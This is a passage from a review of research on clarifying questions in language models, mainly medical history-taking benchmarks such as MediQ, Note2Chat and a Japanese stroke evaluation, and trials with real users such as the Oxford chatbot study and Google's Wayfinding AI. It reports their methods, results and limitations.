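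*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) discourages needless questions without training the model. Its method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question and then simulate ten replies from the user. It groups replies with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups, with a more even spread indicating more uncertainty. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated replies meant a car's luggage space and 40% a storage box. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% meant awards won and 20% nominations. The trunk sentence is more uncertain, so it has higher priority for a clarifying question. The system asks only about the most uncertain requests, up to a fixed share of all requests.

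This separates doubt about what the user means from doubt about the facts. But the method doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, and it depends on the model generating the right question.

| Method | Limit on questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A direct answer wins any tie with a question | With Llama 2, decisions to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random decisions |
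| Wu and colleagues | Penalty for the length of the conversation | The trained model asked about 28% of clear questions, against 10% for the untrained one |
| Zhang and Choi | Fixed share of requests | With GPT-3, asking about 30% of factual questions gave 49% of the benefit of asking about all of them; with Llama 2 7B it gave 26% |
| Kim and colleagues | Penalty for long replies | Some participants found the options overwhelming |
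| *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* | Fixed number of questions during training, with no penalty for each | When free to stop, the model stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details |

On this evidence, training improves what models ask more than it improves their judgement of when to ask. In the last study, for example, the model never chose when to stop during training, so it could not learn that from the reward.

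Length penalties are also a poor measure of annoyance. A six-word question about something the user has already said adds almost nothing to the length of a conversation, but it wastes a turn. One participant complained that CollabLLM did this, and its reward for engaging conversation may even have encouraged extra questions. In DiscoverLLM, the length penalty is capped at one point, so a very long list of options still earns a net reward if it reveals two new preferences.

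A more direct approach is to penalize each turn, as *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) does in a test of existing models. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, often worked out what the user meant but scored far below zero because it took so many turns. GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning, came close to the best possible score. Asking too many questions is therefore also a problem in current models, and a test that measured only final success would not detect it.

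### Training for branching answers and stated assumptions

Most of this work trains models to ask questions, but two projects also train them to give branching answers. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a reward for training a model to choose between asking a question, answering directly and giving an answer that covers several interpretations. The reward includes a fixed penalty for asking, so the model should ask only when the expected gain in accuracy is larger than the penalty.

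*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* trains models only to branch, using the lists of interpretations described earlier. The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous. If an ambiguous request has two valid answers, a reply earns 0.5 for including one and 1 for including both, with no deduction for wrong extras. If the request is clear, extra answers lower the reward, so a reply with one right answer among four earns 0.25. The training data needs only lists of valid answers, which are cheaper to collect than example clarifying questions.

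On questions about short passages, the trained model gave every valid answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% for the same model with instructions alone. It still branched too much on clear questions, where only about 41% of its answers matched the expected one, the same as before training. Training reduced this excess branching more when the task was turning requests into database queries, where a program can check exactly whether two answers agree. On that task, the share of correct answers to clear requests rose from 19% to 75%.

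The trained model also scored 83.0 on a measure of similarity to the expected answers, compared with 75.1 for ACT, an earlier system trained to ask questions. The two systems used different base models, so the difference may not come from branching. As in the REVOIR experiment, the score does not measure the burden on the reader.

None of these projects trains stated assumptions as a separate kind of reply. The nearest equivalent is a branching answer with a single branch, in which the model writes out its interpretation before answering. But the reward depends only on the answers, so the model can receive the full reward even if its interpretation is useless to the reader. When human judges compared interpretations with the answers beside them, about 90% matched. Some of the failures were vague statements such as "The question is ambiguous", which give the user nothing to correct.

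## Clinical history-taking and tests with simulated patients

In a medical consultation, the patient names a problem and the doctor asks about the missing facts until they know enough to act. Doctors call this history-taking, and it is the closest human equivalent of a model's clarifying questions. It is also convenient for testing models, because a medical case comes with a known diagnosis and a written record of the facts a good interviewer should find.

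### How clinicians question patients

A doctor usually begins with an open question, such as "Tell me about your back pain", and lets the patient talk. The patient may mention something the doctor would not have asked about, such as a fall last week. Closed questions, like "Does the pain go down your leg?", then fill in details and help to separate the possible causes. Medical students often learn the mnemonic SOCRATES for this stage. It covers the symptom's site, onset and character, whether it radiates, any associated symptoms, its timing, what exacerbates or relieves it, and its severity. *Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses SOCRATES to check which kinds of detail models miss.

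The doctor also asks about past illnesses, medicines, allergies and habits such as smoking, and checks for warning signs of an emergency, such as numbness in both legs. These warning signs are worth asking about even though the answer is nearly always no. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the emergency, and missing it is 5,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of a question. On average, asking then prevents harm five times as great as the inconvenience.

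The order of questions matters because closed questions steer the conversation towards what the doctor already suspects. A patient asked only about lifting and posture may never mention a fever. A chatbot user's first message is a little like a very short answer to an open question. If the model goes straight to closed questions about ibuprofen, the user may not mention that the pain began with a fall.

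### How often the history is enough

In 1975, Hampton and colleagues asked British hospital doctors to record a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. For 66 of 80 new outpatients, the first diagnosis matched the final one. The physical examination helped in only seven cases, and laboratory tests in another seven. In a similar US study by Peterson and colleagues in 1992, the history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of 80 patients.

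These results show how much doctors can learn by asking questions, but they don't justify answering from a patient's first sentence. The doctors had already asked follow-up questions, and the British doctors also had a letter from another doctor. Examinations and tests also helped confirm diagnoses. In the American study, the doctors' average confidence in the correct diagnosis rose from 7.1 out of 10 after the history to 9.3 after the tests.

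Doctors can also commit to a diagnosis before collecting enough information, which Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) call premature closure in *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*. When Graber and colleagues analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine in 2005, premature closure was the most common fault in the doctors' reasoning. The study included only known errors, so it can't show how often doctors close a case early, and hindsight makes it easy for reviewers to see where a colleague should have kept going. But it does show that training and experience don't remove the temptation to settle on the first plausible answer. A silent default, where a model assumes a missing fact without saying so, is an extreme form of the same mistake.

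### Why patients leave out decisive facts

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *MediQ* that a typical patient lacks the expertise to pick out the relevant information. A man who takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat may think of it as his heart tablet and see no connection with his back. Someone who has noticed black stools may not know that they can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. People may mention embarrassing facts, such as heavy drinking or a loss of bladder control, only when asked directly.

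Patients also rarely list the symptoms they don't have. Someone who writes that their back hurts is unlikely to add that their legs aren't numb, although the absence of numbness is part of what makes it reasonable to discuss painkillers. From the message alone, a model can't tell whether a symptom is absent or the user just didn't mention it. Doctors find out by asking closed questions, which the patient can answer with a definite yes or no.

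In their test, Masuda and colleagues instruct the model to always ask about past illnesses, medicines, allergies, alcohol and smoking. They deduct two points for a technical term that a patient couldn't be expected to know, so a model that asked "Are you on anticoagulation?" would probably lose points.

### CRAFT-MD and MediQ

CRAFT-MD, first described in 2023, helped establish the usual way of testing history-taking in language models. One model plays a patient using a written case, the model under test plays the doctor, and another model grades the result. According to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, the test covers leading the conversation, collecting a complete history and reaching an accurate diagnosis. Li and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the models playing doctors failed to draw out complete information.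 *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* later applied the method to neurosurgical exam questions, with simulated patients in varying states of consciousness. Diagnostic accuracy again fell when the models had to gather the facts in conversation instead of reading them in a written case.

MediQ turned CRAFT-MD's 140 skin cases and MedQA, a large set of medical exam questions, into interviews. The model under test receives the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question about diagnosis or treatment. At each turn it can ask the simulated patient for another fact or choose an answer.

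The table shows how GPT-3.5 did on the MedQA questions.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question and answer options only | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint as well | 45.6% |
| The same, with the option to ask the patient questions | 42.2% |
| The full patient record | 55.8% |

Giving models an explicit option to ask questions reduced accuracy by 11.3% in relative terms across all the models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3. Even with that option, the models asked nothing in most cases, and without it they never asked.

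When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated a question or asked for something that was not in the record. Li and colleagues removed those exchanges and rewrote the remaining answers as an ordinary paragraph. The model's accuracy then rose by 5.7 percentage points and exceeded its score without questions. The questions had therefore produced useful facts, but the model had trouble using them when they were scattered through a conversation.

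Li and colleagues then added a separate step before each turn, in which the model decided whether to ask another question or answer. The model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and explained what information was still missing. If the average of three such ratings was too low, the model used the explanation to write its next question. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had listed their medicines but had not mentioned any liver disease, so it asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. This method closed about half of the accuracy gap between having only the starting information and having the full record. Making the model ask a fixed number of questions worked less well, and accuracy fell when that number was too high.

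When the models had little information, they tended to choose the most common option instead of one that suited the patient. This is the silent default again, and it often scores well on MediQ. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters could answer 60% to 70% of MediQ cases correctly from the opening information alone. A good score may therefore reflect sound guesses about typical patients as much as skill in asking questions.

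### Judging how much is missing

Huang and colleagues designed their own test to keep such guesses from succeeding. Each problem comes in several versions with the same opening information but different correct answers, so a model that always picks the likeliest answer will fail on the others. They also recorded separately whether a model had gathered enough facts to determine the answer and whether it answered correctly.

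On the logic problems, models almost always recognised that something was missing, calling only 0.6% of incomplete problems complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They also had trouble identifying the missing facts. No model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time when two were missing, and none exceeded 20% when three were missing. In conversation, models often stopped before they had enough information, a form of premature closure.

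A poor first question mattered less. In problems with two or three missing facts, models that asked an irrelevant question first and a relevant one second got enough information almost as often as models whose first question was relevant. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. Continuing to ask questions mattered more as the number of missing facts grew.

The medical problems came from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. In a case of pelvic pain, for example, the doctor must first learn whether the pain is acute or chronic, because that determines which examination comes next. Models that asked questions in the correct order gave more accurate final answers, even among models that had gathered all the same facts. A model that knows the decision tree well is likely to both ask in order and interpret the answers correctly, so the order itself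 may not be the cause. Models still made mistakes when they were given the source decision trees.

The order of the questions matters less for the four ibuprofen conditions, which a model can ask about in one message. Finding the cause of the back pain is more like the pelvic pain case, because a fall, a fever and a numb leg would each lead to different follow-up questions. In the logic and gene-regulation problems, models often learned more of what they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns.

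### Deciding, asking or handing over

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic cases covering 49 conditions. They showed each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, which made 200 situations. In each one, a model had to choose a diagnosis from a list, ask for more information or, as a third option, pass the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu did not tell the models how much evidence remained hidden. A model that asked saw a list of questions about the hidden evidence, chose one and received the answer from the case record. It then had to choose a diagnosis or pass the case to a clinician.

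At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. They disagreed even in 37 of the 50 cases with complete evidence. Qwen asked questions most often, Gemini usually gave a diagnosis, and GPT passed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did. Some of these differences may come from the settings, because GPT ran without extended reasoning while the other two used their providers' defaults. But all three models had the same medical facts, so a patient could get a diagnosis from one assistant and a further question from another.

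When given all the evidence in the record, Qwen still asked for more in 50% of cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. Yang and Wu call these unfulfillable requests. Each one wastes a turn in the test, but the question may still be reasonable. The models did not know that the record was complete, and a doctor with the same list of symptoms might want to know something missing from the data. Qwen's 50% rate is a clearer sign of poor judgement when compared with its 80% rate at the lowest level of evidence, because quadrupling the evidence made it only moderately less likely to ask.

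Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen chose its questions well. In 105 situations where Qwen asked a question and there was something to learn, they compared the answer to its chosen question with the answer to a random question from the same list.

| Outcome over 105 situations | After its own question | After a random question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
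| Passed to a clinician | 34 | 45 |

Qwen made 11 more diagnoses after its own questions than after random ones, but only six more correct diagnoses. When it gave a diagnosis, it was right about 65% of the time after its own question and 67% after a random one. The increase in diagnoses was borderline statistically significant, and the increase in correct diagnoses was far from significant. Judged by the decisions that followed, Qwen's questions were little better than random ones. They did seem to make it more willing to give a diagnosis, which is worrying because its accuracy didn't improve.

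Adding the option to ask did not make Qwen safer overall either. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses in the 200 situations. When it could also ask, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong diagnoses. Many of the lost diagnoses were probably on complete records where Qwen asked another question, because the test then ended without an answer. The cases have no agreed best action, so the study can't show which referrals were sensible.

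### Learning to interview from medical notes

Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to take histories, using hospital notes from 4,972 patients with ten conditions that can look alike, such as pneumonia, asthma and heart failure. Another model turned each note into a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Qwen2.5-7B learned from these conversations, then practised on simulated patients.

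The most successful version earned a reward at every turn. A question earned a point if it brought out a new finding from the note. A diagnosis earned more if the correct condition was near the top of the model's list, but the researchers multiplied this reward by the share of findings the model had gathered. A lucky guess after one question therefore earned very little. Unlike the rewards in the previous section, this directly penalizes premature closure.

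The table shows results for 500 patients whose notes were not used in training.

| Model | Average turns | Findings recovered | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 2.0 | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.3 | 15.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9 | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| Note2Chat, rewarded for whole conversations | 27.5 | 55.4% | 62.0% |
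| Note2Chat, rewarded turn by turn | 17.3 | 46.2% | 70.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the longest conversations but recovered only about a third of the findings. GPT-4o missed many basic findings, recovering only 13.6% of those about a symptom's location and 10.1% of those about its severity. The Note2Chat version trained turn by turn recovered fewer findings in fewer turns than the other version, yet diagnosed more patients correctly, so collecting as many facts as possible is not the best aim for an interview.

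Note2Chat was trained on the same ten conditions that the test covered. The general models did not have this training, and they are now old. Zhou and colleagues also compared their model with a practising clinician on 20 cases and found similar results, though they describe this comparison as far from conclusive.

### Stroke cases with a doctor as the patient

Masuda and colleagues used a neurosurgeon instead of a simulated patient. The neurosurgeon played the patient in Japanese in ten fictional cases of stroke and related conditions, and also graded the models. Each model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, before writing up the history and proposing tests and treatment. A model counted as safe enough to support stroke care only if it scored at least 80% overall and made no mistake that could directly threaten the patient's life.

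Of the 18 models, only Claude Fable 5 (87.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) met this standard. The nine models tested in October 2025 averaged 48.7%, and the nine newer ones tested in June 2026 averaged 69.5%. Progress has been fast, although each model attempted each case only once, and the single grader knew which model he was grading.

In the eight cases that were not immediate emergencies, models that asked more questions tended to take better histories (correlation 0.65). Masuda and colleagues suspect that models that asked few questions, particularly Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled on a diagnosis too early (premature closure). But Qwen3-Max used all 20 questions and scored only 61.0% for its histories, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 16.5 questions and scored 52.5%.

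In one of the emergencies, a man in his sixties had just had a stroke, and the model was instead supposed to cut the history short because treatment could not wait. Nine of the 17 life-threatening mistakes occurred in this case, and all nine concerned t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can cause serious bleeding. Four models did not confirm the laboratory results before giving it, and one did not check the patient's blood sugar. As in the ibuprofen example, these models skipped facts that should have determined whether the drug was safe, but here the stakes were much higher.

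The other four models proposed the dose used in Western countries instead of the Japanese one. They may have lacked information about the Japanese dose, or they may have assumed the setting most common in their training data without saying so. A user in Japan who received this answer would have no reason to suspect that the dose depended on the country.

### HealthBench and Microsoft's diagnostic system

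OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, comes closer to ordinary use. It contains 5,000 health conversations. The model being tested writes only the next reply, and another model marks it against criteria written by physicians. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* lists the qualities HealthBench assesses as accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and context awareness. One HealthBench theme, context seeking, covers conversations in which important information is missing and a good reply asks for it. In OpenAI's first results, models generally scored lower on this theme than on sending people to emergency care.

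HealthBench avoids the main weakness of single-reply ratings in training, because its criteria can reward a useful question even though no one answers it. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a user would understand the question, reply correctly or get better advice afterwards. The criteria may also be less suitable in some countries. Masuda and colleagues cite a study of a Japanese translation in which some criteria did not match Japanese medical practice.

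*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tests MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates language models to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. The researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step problems. A separate model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI system asks for it.

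In October 2026, *Science* published a new study of the system. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard journal cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, which are more relevant to everyday medicine, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The large gap on these cases is strong evidence that an AI system can now gather facts and reach a diagnosis better than a general physician, at least when both get their facts from a simulation.

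The scores don't show how much of the advantage came from asking patients good questions. A laboratory result or scan can settle a diagnosis that conversation alone could not, and a chatbot user at home cannot provide test results on request. The simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

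### From a simulated patient to a single message

As in the coding tests, the instructions invite the model to ask questions, so a high score is only weak evidence that it will start an interview by itself. Yang and Wu even told the models that they were working on a benchmark and not caring for a patient.

Simulated patients also know their own medical records unusually well. In an example from *Note2Chat*, the patient reports "a negative rapid strep test and an unremarkable chest x-ray", which is how a doctor would write it. The same patient answers "I'm not sure" when asked about earlier hospital treatment for similar symptoms, presumably because the note didn't mention any. A real patient would be more likely to remember hospital treatment than to describe an X-ray as unremarkable. Even the neurosurgeon who played the patient for Masuda and colleagues knew which facts mattered, and he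 took care to give every model the same answers.

In Yang and Wu's test, the answer to each question came directly from the case record, so the models never encountered a patient who was confidently wrong. Huang and colleagues list ambiguous, changing and inconsistent replies as topics for future work.

Simulated patients don't get tired of answering, either. If 5% of chatbot users gave up at each question, only 42% would remain to read the advice after 17 separate questions, roughly the length of a conversation with the better version of Note2Chat. If the model instead asked four short questions in one message and 5% of users gave up at that point, 95% would remain. A patient who has waited two weeks for an appointment has a good reason to sit through a long history, but someone at home with a sore back may just take a tablet instead of finishing the questions.

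Every case in a diagnostic test has a diagnosis to find, and test designers often choose difficult cases. Most people who ask about ibuprofen, by contrast, have ordinary back pain and need a short, safe answer, so a model tuned to find rare diseases could ask many of them needless questions. A clinician can also examine the patient, arrange another appointment and advise them when to come back.

Most of these tests also allow only some of the possible replies. In MediQ, a model must either ask a question or answer, and in Yang and Wu's test it can also refer the patient. Neither test allows a branching answer, although such an answer would make the interview unnecessary for many people.

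## Trials with people asking health questions

Two research programmes used real people instead of simulated patients. Researchers at Oxford measured whether chatbots helped people make the right decision about a made-up illness. Researchers at Google had people discuss their own health concerns with an assistant that asks questions, and recorded how those people rated the assistant.

### The Oxford trial

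In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's.

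Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* gives the examples of a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including details that didn't matter, so participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot.

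Participants then chose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming one condition from that list counted as a correct answer.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the case.

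| Model | Relevant condition, full scenario | Relevant condition, talking to a participant | Right level of care, full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants themselves did much worse. No chatbot group named a relevant condition more than 34.5% of the time or chose the right level of care more than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

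Bean and colleagues collected these results between August and October 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The conversations are still useful because they show where information was lost.

### Two places where information was lost

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with users this fell to about 69%, which Bean and colleagues take as a sign that users had not told the models everything they needed. There was a larger drop after the conversations, when about half or more of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer.

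The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Clarifying questions could have prevented only the first loss, the drop in the models' rate during conversation. If perfect questions had brought that rate back to 94.9% and participants had still passed on half of what they were told, they would have named a relevant condition about 48% of the time. That is better than the actual 34.5% but still poor. Questions could have improved the choice of level of care even less, because the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time when given every fact, 12 percentage points above the best group of participants using a chatbot.

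To see what users had left out, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to the model's questions. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The sample is also too small to show how much more often an incomplete description led to a wrong decision.

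The Star's news report *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes one of these failures. A participant told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones. The participant had not mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, although both details were in the scenario and would probably have led the chatbot to the right answer. The chatbot could have asked, "Where exactly is the pain, and have you had it before?"

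The same report attributes about half of the chatbots' mistakes to users, but the published count doesn't show that. The 16 conversations in that count are those that began with incomplete information, whether or not they ended in a mistake.

Two other participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly. The model told that person to go to an emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. But the sudden onset was also a decisive fact that one user left out, and the model could have asked about it with a short question.

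Extra information did not always help. In two of the 30 conversations, the model answered correctly at first but added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One seems to have held back a symptom to test whether the chatbot's suggestions would fit it. A model that asked about that symptom would have got an answer, but few designers of simulated users would think to include a user who does this.

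### Simulated users compared with real ones

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and add no new symptoms. It discussed each scenario ten times with each of the three models, which made 300 conversations.

The simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for the real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

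The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also little use for predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 30 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 6 to 10 points higher on the level of care. For naming conditions, there was no visible relationship between simulated and real scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship remains possible.

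One likely reason is that telling GPT-4o to forget its medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. The model can probably still recognise the right condition in a chatbot's list of suggestions, the step where real participants' performance dropped most. This is a problem for the methods in earlier sections that used simulated users to train models or to decide when a model should ask a question, because a reply that works for a simulated patient may fail with a person who doesn't know which part of it matters.

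Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

Bean told The Star's reporter that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, instead of leaving users to write the perfect question. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. That is a large increase, but its importance depends on the starting rate. For example, a rise from 2% of conversations to 12% would still leave most users without a follow-up question.

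A GP who worked on the Oxford study argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. One such study tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. This shows that the advice could be wrong even when a clinician had written the description, but no patients took part, so the test did not measure what ordinary users would have left out.

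The same test also shows that users can mislead a model with details they add. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that when family or friends played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care.

People write differently to a machine, so better models will not fix every cause of missing facts. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, asked 500 people to write reports of simulated symptoms for either an AI chatbot or a doctor. Those who believed they were writing to an AI wrote reports that were less useful for judging urgency. In a university article by Bartsch, the researchers recommend that developers show users examples of good descriptions and program the AI to ask for missing details.

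### Google's question-asking assistant

Google tested such an assistant, called the Wayfinding AI. Sayres, Hao and colleagues developed it through three rounds of interviews with 33 Americans, who used prototypes to discuss their own health questions, such as rib pain or vertigo (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025).

In the first round, ten people compared two versions of the AI. One answered immediately and then asked questions, and the other asked at least four questions before answering. Eight people preferred the version that asked first. One participant said it felt more like talking to a doctor and gave them more confidence, because it asked for more information before answering. Conversations with this version took 4 to 16 turns, compared with 2 to 6 for the other. Nearly everyone answered at least one question from each version.

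In the second round, eleven people compared a revised Wayfinding AI with an ordinary model. Six preferred the Wayfinding AI and three preferred the ordinary model, but only one person in ten directly answered the Wayfinding AI's questions. Its replies were long, with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Participants skimmed the replies and either missed the questions or took them as rhetorical, and one described them as "just questions for me to ask myself".

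People overlooked questions in long answers, even though a question calls for a reply. They may overlook a stated assumption, such as a sentence that begins "I am assuming", even more easily, because most readers don't need to respond to it.

For the third round, the researchers kept the conversation and questions on the left and moved the answer to a separate column on the right. Twelve people tried this layout and an ordinary single column. Six preferred the two columns and four preferred the single column, mostly because it was simpler. When the answer was collapsed behind a button, some people didn't realise they could open it, so the final version always showed it.

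*Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes the finished assistant. At every turn, it asks up to three questions in the left column and shows its "best information so far" in the right. When the user replies, it updates the answer and explains how the reply changed it. This is the mixture described in the first section. A user can still read the answer and ignore the questions, but putting the questions in a separate column makes them harder to miss.

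### What 130 people preferred

In the final study, 130 people used both the Wayfinding AI and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash to discuss a health question of their own. Sayres and colleagues randomised the order and did not tell participants which system was which. Participants spent at least three minutes with each one, rated it, and compared the two.

| Aspect | Satisfaction with each system | Direct comparison |
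|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding higher | Wayfinding preferred |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding higher | Wayfinding preferred |
| Tailoring to the user's situation | Wayfinding higher | Wayfinding preferred |
| Understanding of the user's goal | Wayfinding higher | Wayfinding preferred |
| Efficiency | Wayfinding higher | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | No clear preference |
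| Choice for a future health topic | Not rated | No clear preference |

Most surprisingly, the last row shows no clear preference for using the Wayfinding AI next time, even though people found it more helpful and better suited to their situation. Perhaps they valued its questions for this concern but expected to want a quick answer for another. The unfamiliar layout may also have put some of them off.

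Most participants let the researchers see their conversations. The Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a clarifying question in 87.7% of these conversations, compared with 8.0% for Gemini. Conversations averaged 4.51 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.69 with Gemini. The difference came from people who wanted to know the cause of their symptoms, who averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini. Conversations on other topics, such as diet or a vaccine, averaged 3.43 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 4.44 with Gemini, but this difference was not statistically significant.

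These results suggest that people tolerate questions well when they are trying to explain a symptom. They don't show how many people would give up, because all participants had agreed to stay for at least three minutes.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout, because Gemini had one column and the Wayfinding AI had two. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that their findings reflect both changes. The different layouts also limited the blinding, since participants could easily see that the two systems worked differently even without knowing their names. Testing a two-column version of Gemini without the questions would have shown how much of the preference came from the layout.

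A more important limitation is that the researchers measured participants' opinions and did not check whether anyone made a better decision. They told participants not to treat the information as advice or act on it. A user might feel well understood by an assistant that asks three sensible questions and then gives wrong advice.

### Does asking lead to better decisions?

Together, the Oxford trial and Google's study show that people often leave out important facts and that many welcome being asked for them. It seems reasonable to expect that asking would improve decisions, but neither study tested this. The Oxford trial, which measured decisions, did not vary whether the chatbot asked questions, and Google did not measure decisions when it varied the questions.

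A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested part of the link. It randomly assigned people through the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom assistant, and 13,917 people completed a conversation about their own symptoms. In one version the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. Two versions asked standard history-taking questions, and two chose their own questions. One of the latter two, a variant of the Wayfinding AI, also showed a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn.

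The researchers then asked participants what a doctor or other professional had diagnosed, and checked whether it was among the assistant's top five suggestions. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version. Each also beat it separately, including the one that showed provisional lists, so giving an early answer did not cancel the benefit of asking questions. The versions with standard questions included the diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

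This is the strongest evidence so far that asking questions helps a model when real people describe real symptoms. However, most of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled never completed a conversation, and only 1,228 reported a usable diagnosis. If impatient people were more likely to give up when the assistant questioned them, the interviewing versions would have kept the more cooperative users and looked better than they were.

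The study also measured only whether the right diagnosis appeared in the assistant's list. Participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use a correct suggestion, so a better list may improve decisions by much less than 27.57%.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of their symptoms and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom app that asks users questions, and answered again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but hardly changed with ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

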